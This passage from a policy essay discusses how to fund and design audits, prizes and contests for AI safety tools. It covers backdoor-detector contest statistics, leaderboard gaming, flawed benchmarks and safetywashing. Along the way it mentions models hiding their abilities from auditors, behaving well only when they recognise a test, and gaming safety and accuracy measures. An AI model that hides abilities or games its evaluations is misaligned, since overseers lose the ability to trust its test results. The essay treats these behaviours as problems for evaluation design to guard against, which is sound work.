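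The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require developers of the most advanced models to hire an "independent verification organisation" for regular audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would license these organisations. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, auditors under SB 315 check whether a company follows its own safety framework, while auditors under the draft bill would also judge whether its precautions are adequate for catastrophic risks.

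This difference matters to toolmakers. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. To confirm that the company did so, an auditor needs little more than access to its records and some software to organise them. To judge whether the test was good enough, the auditor may need to find out whether the model concealed its abilities, which requires much better tools. If the law requires only the first check, an auditor who buys the expensive tools will charge more and may lose the contract.

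Mandates can therefore lead companies to buy the cheapest tool that satisfies the rule. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". The problem is probably worse when a company pays its own auditor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

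A tougher law would help, but it might increase the pressure on auditors. A Trahan aide told Transformer that the final bill would require companies to do whatever their auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. That would give companies even more reason to look for a lenient auditor, and CAISI would have to use its licences to keep standards up. It was also doubtful that the draft bill would pass, since House Democrats signalled that they would oppose it before the midterm elections and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

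It would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, which could end the Illinois audits before they began. Federal audits might take their place, but a toolmaker could not be sure they would require the same product. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a staff member of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, describes bills, study measures and pilots from California to Connecticut. If those states set different standards, each would offer only a small market.

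An AMC can offer payment for a test that nobody yet knows how to perform, whereas a law can hardly require companies to pass one. Donors could complement the law by topping up payments only for audits that go beyond the legal minimum. If a basic audit cost $1 million and a more thorough one cost $3 million, donors could offer the extra $2 million for each thorough audit, so they would not be paying for anything the law already required. Regulators could raise the minimum once the thorough audit had become routine.

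### Government buyers, insurers and a shared fund

Governments could also create demand as customers. If the US government bought AI services only from data centres that could prove which model they were running, suppliers would have to install the necessary tools or lose its business. RAND recommends its secure data centres for national security and emergency response, where governments are the obvious buyers. Such purchases would probably favour security tools over devices that restrict training, because an agency buying an AI service needs to protect its data and has no particular reason to stop the supplier from developing better models.

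Insurers might pay for assurance indirectly by charging lower premiums to companies that pass a credible audit. Koivula and Tlaie see this as a strong potential incentive but identify two obstacles. Some AI risks are global and could affect many policyholders at once, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. Developers also have little reason to buy insurance unless they are liable for the harm they cause. Even if both problems were solved, insurers would want tools that predict the claims they have to pay and would have no interest in proof that a government was keeping to a treaty.

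Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pool money for independent assessments. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them, so no company could hire a lenient one. Assessors who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period.

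Such a fund could offer an AMC with little extra administration, because it would already know how many audits it planned to buy. It could promise several years of payments for tools that met its assessors' needs. If five contributors each paid $10 million a year, the fund would have $50 million a year, and two-fifths of one year's income would cover the $20 million margin in the audit-tool example. But the companies would have to agree to join, and those that did might press for cheaper or less intrusive audits. They would also have little reason to let the fund buy inference-only devices for their own data centres unless a government required it or their competitors accepted the same limits.

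## Writing a target that only real progress can meet

A target combines a goal, a measure and a pass mark. The goal is what the funder wants, the measure is what someone records in the test, and the pass mark is the result that earns the money. For the data-centre device, the goal might be to let a foreign government tell whether a site is training models. The measure might be the share of hidden training runs the device detects in a trial, with a pass mark of 99%.

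The goal, the measure and the pass mark can each be wrong even if the other two are sound. The goal is too narrow if an operator could break the agreement without training anything, such as by running copies of a stolen model. The measure fails if every hidden run in the trial uses the same disguise, because a device could catch them all and still miss a run disguised another way. A pass mark of 80% would let an operator hide one run in five, while 99.99% might discourage everyone from entering. A stricter pass mark does not fix a bad measure, since a device that catches 99.99% of runs in one disguise may still be useless against another.

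Bad measures are especially dangerous when money depends on them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal it stands for once people are rewarded for raising it. The reward gives entrants a new reason to look for the easiest way to raise the measure, which may not advance the goal at all.

### Accuracy through silence

Rehse, Valet and Walter illustrate the law with a safety test that checks whether a model avoids certain keywords. Developers could train the model to avoid those words while still producing unsafe content using other words. The milestone they suggest, factual accuracy, has a similar weakness, because a model can avoid false statements by declining to answer.

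Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 900 right. Model B answers only the 100 easiest and gets 99 right. B wins if the measure is the number of false statements (1 against 100) or the share of answers that are false (1% against 10%), even though most users would prefer A.

The funder could instead give one point for a correct answer, nothing for a refusal and minus k points for a false answer. A model with a chance p of being right then scores p − k(1 − p) points on average when it answers, so answering raises its expected score only when p is above k/(k + 1). If k is 4, the threshold is 80%, and A beats B by 500 points to 95. If k is 9, the threshold is 90%, and B wins by 90 points to 0. The funder therefore has to decide how much worse a false answer is than no answer, which may differ between medical advice and a search engine.

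Rehse, Valet and Walter propose three safeguards. The first is red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Some participants would challenge the model and others would check whether it had really misbehaved. Because different people try different attacks, a developer would find it harder to prepare for all of them. The contract should also specify how long the red team works and how it is paid. Surviving ten hours of attack is easier than surviving a thousand, and a red team that gets the same fee whatever it finds has little reason to look hard.

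The second safeguard is to pair each safety test with a usefulness test. This would stop B from winning, but only if the usefulness test includes questions like those in the safety test. Otherwise a developer could win by training a model to write excellent essays but refuse every difficult factual question.

### What happened to the public leaderboard

The third safeguard is public comparison. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Rehse, Valet and Walter call Chatbot Arena "pretty robust" and difficult to game.

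Four months later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies had been testing many private versions of a model and publishing only the best one's score. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before the company released Llama 4. Many of them disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Picking the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

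LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a company that can choose between noisy scores will choose the higher one. LMArena's better objection was that Singh and colleagues' simulation overstated the gain. One passage of their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena said the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

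The margins of error in the experiment were about 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. The gain shrinks as more people vote, so LMArena's figure is plausible too. Both figures are far below 100 points, but in the experiment a difference of 17 points corresponded to four places in the ranking, which could easily decide who reaches a milestone first.

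Developers can also tailor a model to the voters. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site. The Decoder reported that Meta later acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for the leaderboard, and that the ordinary version did significantly worse. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues found that adding Arena conversations to a model's training data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this test used an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, so it did not show what would happen with human voters.

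Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena limit companies to, for example, three private versions at a time and publish every score. Arena adopted neither recommendation. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows companies to test several unreleased versions. When a company releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

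New votes are a reasonable way to correct a lucky score on a leaderboard, even a month later, but they come too late for a funder that has already paid the winner. A funder that uses public voting to award a milestone should therefore count only votes cast after each team has named its final entry.

### How many tests a backdoor detector should pass

The same problem of luck arises with tests that have right and wrong answers. Suppose a funder wants to pay for a tool only if it detects at least 95% of backdoors like those Jane Street planted for its contest. The funder wants to be 95% confident of this, meaning that a tool whose true detection rate is below 95% should have at most a 5% chance of passing.

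If a tool detects each backdoor with probability q, and the trials are independent, it detects all n backdoors with probability q^n. A tool with a detection rate of exactly 95% has a 5.1% chance of succeeding in all of 58 trials and a 4.8% chance in all of 59. The funder therefore needs 59 successes in 59 trials to bring that chance below 5%.

A tool that detects only 90% of backdoors would pass with probability 0.9^59, or 0.2%. But with 500 independent submissions of that quality, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.9^59)^500, or about 63%. The funder would then probably pay for a tool that misses twice as many backdoors as the target allows. Five hundred submissions is plausible, since Palisade's small bounty for misbehaving agents attracted 295.

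One solution is to limit entries, since with only ten submissions the chance that one wins by luck falls to 2%. But the limit has to apply to the whole contest, not just to each team, because 50 teams with ten attempts each also make 500 submissions, and one team can register under several names.

A second test with new models is more practical for an open contest. Of 500 tools with a 90% detection rate, about one would pass the first test by luck. That tool would then have to pass another 59 trials, which cuts the chance of paying for a bad tool to about 0.2%.

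The models in the final test must be held out, so that entrants have not seen or trained on them. Repeated scoring can also reveal the answers. Suppose a team submits a list of which models have backdoors and learns how many answers were right. It can then change one answer at a time and see whether the total rises or falls. For a test with 59 models, 60 submissions would reveal every answer, even to a team that could not detect backdoors at all. Entrants could practise on one set of models as often as they liked, but the funder should use the final set only once.

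Requiring a perfect score also makes it hard for good tools to pass. A larger test that allows a few misses gives the same 95% confidence and distinguishes much better between good and bad tools, as the table shows.

| True detection rate | Chance of detecting 59 out of 59 | Chance of detecting at least 177 out of 181 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 99% | 55% | 96% |

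With the larger test, the chance that any of 500 tools with a 90% detection rate passes is only about 2%. A team with an excellent tool can be fairly sure of winning, which makes the prize worth more to it. But the funder has to prepare three times as many backdoored models.

A program that flags every model would pass any of the tests described so far. The funder therefore also needs to include clean models and set a limit on false alarms. If a tool raises no false alarms on 59 clean models, the funder can be 95% confident that it wrongly flags no more than 5% of clean models. A limit of 1% requires 299 clean models with no false alarms.

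The rarer backdoors are, the stricter the limit on false alarms should be. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a tool that detects 95% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models would raise about 51 alarms per 1,000 models, about 50 of them false. With a 1% false-alarm rate, there would still be about ten false alarms for each real one. An auditor might accept that ratio if each alarm took an hour to check, but not if it took a month.

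This arithmetic doesn't help if the backdoors are too similar. If one engineer planted all 181 the same way, the test would show only that the tool detects that engineer's method. Several independent groups should plant them, preferably with a bonus for each backdoor the tools miss. The clean models also need the same amount of extra training as the others, on harmless data. Otherwise a tool could pass by detecting the extra training instead of the backdoors.

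### Broken questions and old questions

A funder who uses an existing benchmark doesn't have to make a new test, but any mistakes in the benchmark become part of the funder's target. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, each with automatic tests that check a model's solution. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after trying to remove problems that were impossible to solve.

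OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests were so narrow that they could reject a working solution written differently from the expected one. OpenAI also found evidence that models had been trained on the answers. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the remaining failures reflected limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark.

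The flawed problems come to about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If a funder had set a pass mark of 90% in 2024, a model that solved every problem but never guessed what the faulty tests required would have failed with about 84%. The easiest way to pass would have been to memorise the answers. The same thing can happen with any benchmark. As models improve, broken questions make up more of what they still get wrong, so reaching a high pass mark depends on the least reliable part of the test.

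OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company withdrew its endorsement. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. An outside audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some required the model to give a piece of code exactly the same name the original programmer had used.

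The two audits of SWE-bench Pro disagree about how many tasks are broken, partly because "broken" can mean unfair or impossible. Even the lower figure would ruin a test that requires a perfect score. In the backdoor example, suppose each planted backdoor had a 2% chance of not working, so that there was nothing to detect. All 59 would work only 30% of the time, so a flawless tool would fail 70% of the time. With the larger test, which allows four misses, the same tool would pass 70% of the time. The funder should check that every backdoor works before the contest, and let entrants challenge questions afterwards under rules it has already published.

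Benchmarks also become too easy. SWE-bench Verified's own publisher rejected it 18 months after introducing it as a new standard. Cybench, the hacking benchmark that won a SafeBench prize, stopped distinguishing between the strongest models within about two years. A target written today for payment in 2030 could be impossible to meet because the questions are faulty, or trivial because an ordinary model can answer them by then.

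A target is safer if the funder fixes the test procedure years ahead and leaves the questions until later. For example, the funder could promise to pay for a tool that detects 95% of backdoors planted by three independent groups in the strongest openly available model at the time of the test. The groups would prepare the models a few months beforehand. Entrants would know the detection rate they had to reach and how the funder would measure it, but they could not memorise the questions because nobody would have written them yet.

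This makes the target harder to predict, because a backdoor may be more difficult to find in a 2030 model than in a current one. A company deciding whether to invest would have to allow for that. Still, auditors have little use for a tool that works only on obsolete models, so it seems right for the target to change as models advance. The funder could reduce the uncertainty by running a yearly practice round and publishing the results.

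The funder might also require the tool to beat a simple alternative, such as prompting a general-purpose model to look for backdoors. If that alternative already detected 95% of them in 2030, the funder would have no reason to pay a specialist company to do the same.

### When judges decide

Expert judges can recognise a useless product that passes every written test, but they can also refuse to pay for reasons the entrants did not expect. This ended badly in the XPRIZE contest Feed the Next Billion, which sought alternatives to chicken breasts and fish fillets.

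The contest began in December 2020 with a $15 million purse. The three best products would win $7 million, $2 million and $1 million, and the rest would go to earlier rounds and a separate bonus prize. According to AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists*, several companies left in early 2023 after a rule change gave the main sponsor a 90-day right of first refusal over their investment and licensing deals. Six finalists presented their products in Abu Dhabi in July 2024. That autumn they learned that none of them would get any of the $10 million meant for the top three.

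Four finalists said in a joint statement that they had met all the pass/fail criteria and that, under the rules, the prizes should then have gone to the three highest-scoring teams. Judge Kantha Shelke, a food scientist, told AgFunderNews that no team had reached the minimum score. A contestant replied that the public guidelines did not mention a minimum. Both accounts could be accurate if the judges applied a minimum that the guidelines left out.

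XPRIZE's *UPDATE ON FTNB* (2024) said the teams had come close, and noted that its judges had "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to declare a winner. XPRIZE had also advertised the top prize for the "most innovative and practical solution" that met the requirements, which calls for judgement, so it was probably entitled to keep the money. But a team deciding how much to spend needs to know what will win, and some contestants said they would not have entered had they known how the decision would be made.

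The written criteria had also caused trouble. One contestant said that many teams had developed a product for the contest instead of one they could sell, for example by raising its protein content to match meat at the expense of taste. So the finalists may have distorted their products to satisfy the measurements and then lost on the judges' overall view.

A numerical test lets a team estimate its chances, applies equally to unknown and famous entrants, and leaves less to argue about. It is better when the measure closely matches the goal. A jury is better when the funder cannot list in advance everything that matters, or when an entrant might meet the target in a way that defeats its purpose. But Delaney observes that entrants may try to guess what the judges like and concentrate on looking good. Juries also take up experts' time.

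### A jury for "solving alignment"

Delaney's possible grand prize for solving alignment would rely entirely on the judgement of a diverse expert panel. The argument for a panel is that any numerical test would be worse, because nobody can list the situations in which a future system must behave well, and a system that recognised the test could behave well during it and badly afterwards.

The voting rule would greatly affect the chance that a correct solution is approved. Suppose each of nine judges has a 90% chance of accepting a correct solution and a 20% chance of accepting a wrong one. If their errors are independent, a unanimous vote would approve a correct solution only 39% of the time. Requiring at least seven votes would raise this to 95%, with just a 0.03% chance of approving a wrong one.

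The judges' errors would probably not be independent, because the judges would read the same papers and discuss the same arguments. A subtle mistake that fooled one could fool the rest. Diversity helps only if the panel includes people who would look for different mistakes. Delaney suggests that advanced AI could eventually help judge prizes. That might work for checking a proof or repeating an experiment, but it would be a poor way to decide whether AI systems can be trusted, because the AI helping the panel might have the same fault the panel was looking for.

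A wrong decision could also do far more harm than wasting the prize money. If a respected panel announced that alignment was solved, developers might release systems they would otherwise have held back. The panel should therefore spend a long time inviting people to refute a proposed solution, and pay those who find serious flaws, before it votes. That would delay the award and make the prize less attractive to entrants, but a hasty award would be worse than none. Given these difficulties, Delaney seems right to prefer rewarding smaller improvements.

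### Using both

For most assurance tools, a funder can use a numerical test to decide who qualifies and a panel to catch cheating. In the backdoor contest, tools that passed the final test would go to a small panel with access to their code. The panel could reject a tool only on grounds published beforehand, such as having obtained the answers, exploiting an accident in how the organisers prepared the models, or failing to run on another organisation's computers. It would have to give written reasons, and it could not raise the pass mark or reject a tool for being unimpressive.

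Feed the Next Billion also combined measurements with judges, but gave the judges such a broad role that passing the measurements did not guarantee a prize. A narrow veto gives less protection, because a tool might have a fault that the published grounds don't cover. The funder can accept that risk more easily if it has tested the rules in a small pilot contest and asked people to find ways around them.

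Where quality is hard to measure, a jury could first choose the most promising explanations of a model's behaviour, and the funder could then test whether they predict what the model does in new situations. This would save the funder from testing hundreds of entries and prevent a persuasive but wrong explanation from winning.

### Paying for capability by mistake

A target can be precise, fair and impossible to cheat, and still reward something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They first combined each model's results on 12 ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results among 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety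 benchmark matched their ranking by capability.

The table shows some of the results. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to look less safe.

| Benchmark | What a higher score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
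| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| GCG attacks | It resists automatically generated attacks | −28% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found high correlations for around half of the benchmarks. The correlation was 78% for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that researchers use to study how people might supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves. A developer could improve its results on such benchmarks just by training a larger model, and present this as progress on safety.

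Even the choice of scoring formula can affect which model wins. The Brier score, which the Stanford prediction contest uses, combines accuracy with calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model A always claims to be certain and is right 90% of the time, while model B claims to be 70% sure and is right 70% of the time. A's Brier score is 0.10 and B's is 0.21. Lower is better, so A wins, even though only B's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

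This is a problem for the EU plan's accuracy milestones. If larger models make fewer false statements anyway, the EU could pay for improvements that developers were already going to make for their customers, even if everyone followed the rules.

The correlations come from models available up to 2024, and the relationships may have changed since. They also describe differences between existing models, so they do not rule out a new technique that improves truthfulness without improving anything else. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a test that produced random scores would have one too. Ren and colleagues did not cover backdoors, because that field had no well-established benchmark.

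Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. A funder can do more by giving all entrants the same model and paying them according to how much they improve its safety. They are sceptical of informal agreements among researchers to hold the model constant, because later work tends to ignore them, but a funder can make this a condition of payment. The funder should also check that the winning technique works on a second, stronger model, because it may be useful only on the contest model.

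Rewards can also affect how fast developers build more capable systems. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between developers who can follow safety precautions or skip them. A careful developer moves at speed 1 and a careless one at a higher speed, s. The winner gets a large prize, but a careless winner has probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything.

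When the risk of disaster, p, lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), developers as a group would do better to be careful, but competition pushes them to skip precautions. If careless developers are 50% faster (s = 1.5), this range is 33% to 78%. Han and colleagues then let careful developers reward each other by sharing staff or knowledge, which slows the giver and speeds up the recipient. If the giver loses 0.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 1, developers who give rewards can compete with careless ones once the risk exceeds 67%, instead of 78%. But few developers go on giving rewards, because they do better by being careful, accepting help and giving none.

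In most versions of the model, punishing careless developers works at least as well as rewards when precautions are worthwhile. But when the risk is low, strong punishment can suppress useful innovation, and rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is.

The model has no outside funder, so it does not predict what a cash prize would do. It also assumes that a careful developer can go faster without adding danger. In practice, a developer might pass a safety test and still build a dangerous system, and prize money would help it do so sooner. The amounts proposed so far are small compared with a leading laboratory's budget, so this effect would probably be slight. A funder worried about this can limit the prize to tools that work on other companies' models and exclude any target that a developer could reach just by making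 its own model more capable.

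## Setting the reward and making the promise credible

Teams won't pursue even a well-written target if the reward is too small or if they doubt that the funder will pay it. A sensible reward is at least the smallest amount that would persuade capable teams to try, and no more than the result is worth to society. In the earlier two-team example, the smallest amount that would persuade the strong team was $6.7 million.

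The funder knows neither figure. Teams know their own costs, but they have a reason to exaggerate them. The value of the result often depends on events that nobody can forecast well. Suppose the data-centre device would be worth $1 billion if governments signed an agreement that relied on it, and nothing otherwise. The device is worth $100 million if the chance of an agreement is 10%, but only $10 million if the chance is 1%. The upper limit is lower still if someone would have built the device two years later anyway, because the reward then buys only two years of extra use.

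Rehse, Valet and Walter advise setting the reward high when in doubt. If the reward is too small, years can be wasted because the funder may not find out for a long time that nobody is working on the problem. Too large a reward uses up money that could have paid for other safety work. Their advice seems right for a device worth $100 million, but not for one worth $10 million, because a generous reward could easily exceed the value of the result.

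### Asking developers what they need

For the EU's safety milestones, Rehse, Valet and Walter propose a survey that uses choice-matching. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, developed this method for questions whose answers nobody can check. It links each answer to a second question that has real consequences for the respondent. The EU's survey would have five steps:

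1. The EU announces that it intends to commit significant funding.
2. Developers register, and only those that do so can win the next reward.
3. The EU picks some of them at random and asks each for the smallest reward that would make it try to reach the milestone first. It also asks how much each would pay for an advanced AI processor.
4. The EU offers each firm processors at the price named by the firm whose stated minimum reward is most similar. Ideally, the firm has to buy them.
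5. The EU looks at the stated minimums and sets a reward that would attract as many firms as it wants and can afford.

Suppose the EU surveys three invented firms, and each has to buy 100 processors. The table shows what happens if they all answer honestly.

| Firm | Smallest reward it would accept | What a processor is worth to it | Price it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $6 million | $30,000 | $30,000, named by Birch |
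| Birch | $7 million | $30,000 | $30,000, named by Alder |
| Cedar | $12 million | $40,000 | $30,000, named by Birch |

If Alder claims to need $11 million, Cedar becomes the closest match. Alder then has to pay $40,000 each for 100 processors that are worth $30,000 each to it, so it loses $1 million. This penalty works only if firms that need larger rewards also value processors more highly. Rehse, Valet and Walter think they would, because those firms' plans would use more computing power.

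Rehse, Valet and Walter say the survey also discourages firms from understating their needs, but a low price benefits the buyer. Suppose a fourth firm, Dogwood, gave the same answers as Cedar. Cedar would then pay $40,000 per processor if it was honest, but only $30,000 if it claimed to need $7 million. A firm also has no reason to choose the price it names carefully, since only other firms pay that price.

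The EU could fix both problems by drawing the price at random, a common technique in economics experiments. A firm would buy only if the random price was no higher than the price its match had named. Sometimes the EU would use the firm's own named price instead, so the firm would have a reason to name it honestly. If the random price was equally likely to fall anywhere between $20,000 and $50,000, Alder would gain about $1,700 per processor on average by matching with Birch, and nothing by matching with Cedar. Cedar would gain about $6,700 by matching with Dogwood and $5,000 by matching with Birch, so both firms would do best by being honest.

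Processors are a poor choice for the second question if firms can freely buy and resell them, because every firm would name roughly the market price, whatever reward it needed. Non-public training data, the alternative suggested by Rehse, Valet and Walter, may work better because it often has no market price.

A more serious weakness is that the firms' answers help set a reward they hope to win. Suppose the EU wants to attract two firms, so it sets the reward at the second-lowest stated minimum. If everyone is honest, that is $7 million. If Alder claims to need $11 million, the reward rises to $11 million. With a 50% chance of winning, Alder gains $2 million on average, twice what it loses on processors under the original rule. *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (Zawojska and Krawczyk, 2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary surveys, where people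 understate what they would pay for a public project if they think their answers will set their share of the cost.

By colluding, Alder and Birch can avoid even the loss on processors. If both claim to need $11 million, each is the other's closest match and still pays $30,000. Cvitanić and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could agree to swap the meanings of the answers, but doubt they would gain from it. Their doubt is reasonable for a survey about a consumer product, but not for one that sets the respondents' own reward. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that a survey designer cannot prevent this kind of relabelling without knowing something about what the respondents expect.

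Misunderstanding can also make honesty unprofitable. Suppose Cedar thinks it is negotiating the price of processors and names a price of $15,000. Alder could then claim to need $11 million and buy processors for half of what they are worth to Alder.

Zawojska and Krawczyk tested choice-matching by asking people in Warsaw how much extra tax they would pay for solar panels in public places. The method requires a limited number of possible answers, so the researchers sorted the amounts into bands. People named significantly higher amounts than in an ordinary survey, but nobody knows what they would truly pay, so the result does not show that they were more honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of such methods, adds that participants reported understanding the choice-matching version less well.

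The standard version also needs at least two more respondents than possible answers, so a choice between "high" and "low" requires at least four firms. Rehse, Valet and Walter recognise the risks of collusion and misunderstanding, and claim only that a carefully designed survey could give a good approximation. That seems plausible for a contest open to dozens of small teams, but much less plausible for a milestone that only a few large developers could reach.

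### Experts, auctions and a growing purse

A funder could instead ask experts to value the result, as the designers of the vaccine AMC did. Gavi's *Implementation Working Group IWG Report* shows that one group had to recommend terms such as how long supply commitments would last and the cap on the tail price. Invest in Results' *Saving Lives through Advance Market Commitments* reports that agreeing on a price was harder than writing the specification.

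Experts are more useful for estimating the upper limit of a reward than the lower one. A funder could learn which results researchers value most by asking 20 of them to divide an imaginary budget among ten possible targets. But the people who best understand the cost of verification hardware may work for companies that hope to win the reward.

An auction gives firms a reason to reveal their costs. Suppose each firm bids the smallest reward it would accept, and the lowest bidder wins the exclusive right to a reward equal to the second-lowest bid. Alder would bid $6 million and receive $7 million if it succeeded. It has no reason to exaggerate, because its bid affects whether it wins the auction but not how much it would receive. However, only Alder would work on the problem, so the funder would lose the benefit of several teams trying. If the funder used the same rule to choose two firms,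 it would have to promise each of them the third-lowest bid, which is Cedar's $12 million.

Auctions work better once products exist. UNICEF asked vaccine manufacturers for supply offers in several rounds. The third round brought the first cut in the tail price, according to *Advanced Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines*, the AMC's annual report for 2013–2014. A manufacturer could also improve its offer by giving up its right to raise prices with inflation. Competing offers could help a funder buy monitoring devices that had already passed their tests, but not choose who should invent them.

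The funder could also start with a small purse and increase it until someone claims it. *Making Markets for Vaccines*, an early plan for AMCs, includes a section on improving the terms over time. The funder doesn't need to know anyone's costs, because the purse grows until some team finds the work worthwhile. But a team with a finished device might wait for more money. If an $8 million purse grows by 25% a year and the team's capital costs 10% a year, waiting a year pays if a rival has less than a 12% chance of claiming the purse in that time.

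The funder can remove this temptation by raising the purse more slowly than the team's cost of capital. The team may still put off starting, because waiting offers a larger prize for the same cost. A growing purse is therefore safest when many teams are competing and a few years' delay would do little harm, which is not true of most AI safety tools.

### Why a team might not believe the funder

A funder gains by promising a generous reward before the work begins, but once the device exists, the funder would do better to pay less or add a condition. Economists call this time inconsistency. A philanthropic funder may even feel justified in breaking its promise, since the money saved could pay for more safety research. John Harrison faced this problem when Parliament changed the terms of the longitude reward after he had built his watch.

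If teams doubt that a funder will pay, it has to offer a larger prize, even if it would have kept its word. If the strong team thinks there is a 25% chance the funder will not pay, the smallest prize it will accept rises from $6.7 million to $8.9 million.

A binding contract lets the winner sue if the funder doesn't pay. The funder can also put the money in escrow, where a third party holds it until someone meets the conditions. Kremer and colleagues show that escrow helps only if the funder cannot take the money back for another purpose. If it can, it will bargain over the price as though it were spending its own money, and in their model the AMC then gives a manufacturer no extra reason to invest. Giving the manufacturer the right to sue if the money is diverted solves this problem.

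A funder with money in escrow can still refuse to pay by claiming that the winning device does not qualify. Kremer, in *Creating Markets for New Vaccines Part II*, therefore considers the rules on eligibility and price more important to credibility than a separate account. An independent adjudicator should decide whether a device qualifies, and the contract should set out how the rules can be changed.

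The vaccine AMC had a binding contract, an independent committee and a procedure for amendments. According to Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works*, the World Bank held the donors' payments on its own balance sheet and recorded a matching liability, rather than using a separate escrow account. Gavi's *Innovative Finance Mechanisms* notes that the Bank also promised to provide the money even if donors paid late. Manufacturers therefore did not have to worry about whether a donor such as the Italian government would pay on time.

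Under Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011), nobody could appeal against the committee's rulings. The committee could change the technical criteria only if it found that no manufacturer could meet them in time, and it could not make them stricter. This is a good rule for AI targets too, because it protects a team that has already designed its product to meet the original criteria. But relaxing the criteria is unfair to a team that has spent extra money to meet them, so the funder might pay more for a product that meets the original criteria.

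Changes to the main agreement had to be in writing and signed by Gavi and the World Bank, who also had to consult the donors. The agreement did not require the manufacturers' consent, even though it took precedence over their supply contracts. Gavi and the World Bank could also jointly suspend payments for several reasons, including a vaccine losing its licence or an "irremediable dilution" in how far the AMC was meeting its objectives, which could cover many things. If they could not fix the problem, they could cancel the commitment to the manufacturer concerned.

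Vaccine manufacturers may have accepted these terms because they trusted the World Bank and expected to sell to Gavi for years. A start-up building a data-centre monitor would have less reason to trust a new AI safety foundation, so it should ask for a veto over changes that affect it and a narrower list of reasons for cancellation.

### Choosing the remaining rules

**One winner or several.** Giving the whole reward to one winner encourages teams to aim for the best result, but a slightly worse device earns nothing. Suppose a funder has $10 million, and two devices detect 99% and 98% of hidden training runs. If the funder divides the money in proportion to the detection rates, each team gets about $5 million, so the team with the better device earns little extra even though its device misses half as many runs.

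The funder could instead divide the money in proportion to how many times each device halves the miss rate. Starting from 10%, the better device achieves about 3.3 halvings and the other 2.3, so they would earn $5.9 million and $4.1 million. This suits problems where several tools are useful, perhaps because they catch different disguises. But a team might enter two nearly identical devices to collect two shares, so the funder should pay only for what each device adds to the others.

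Payment can also depend on quantity. In the vaccine AMC, each manufacturer's share of the fund was proportional to the supply it promised.

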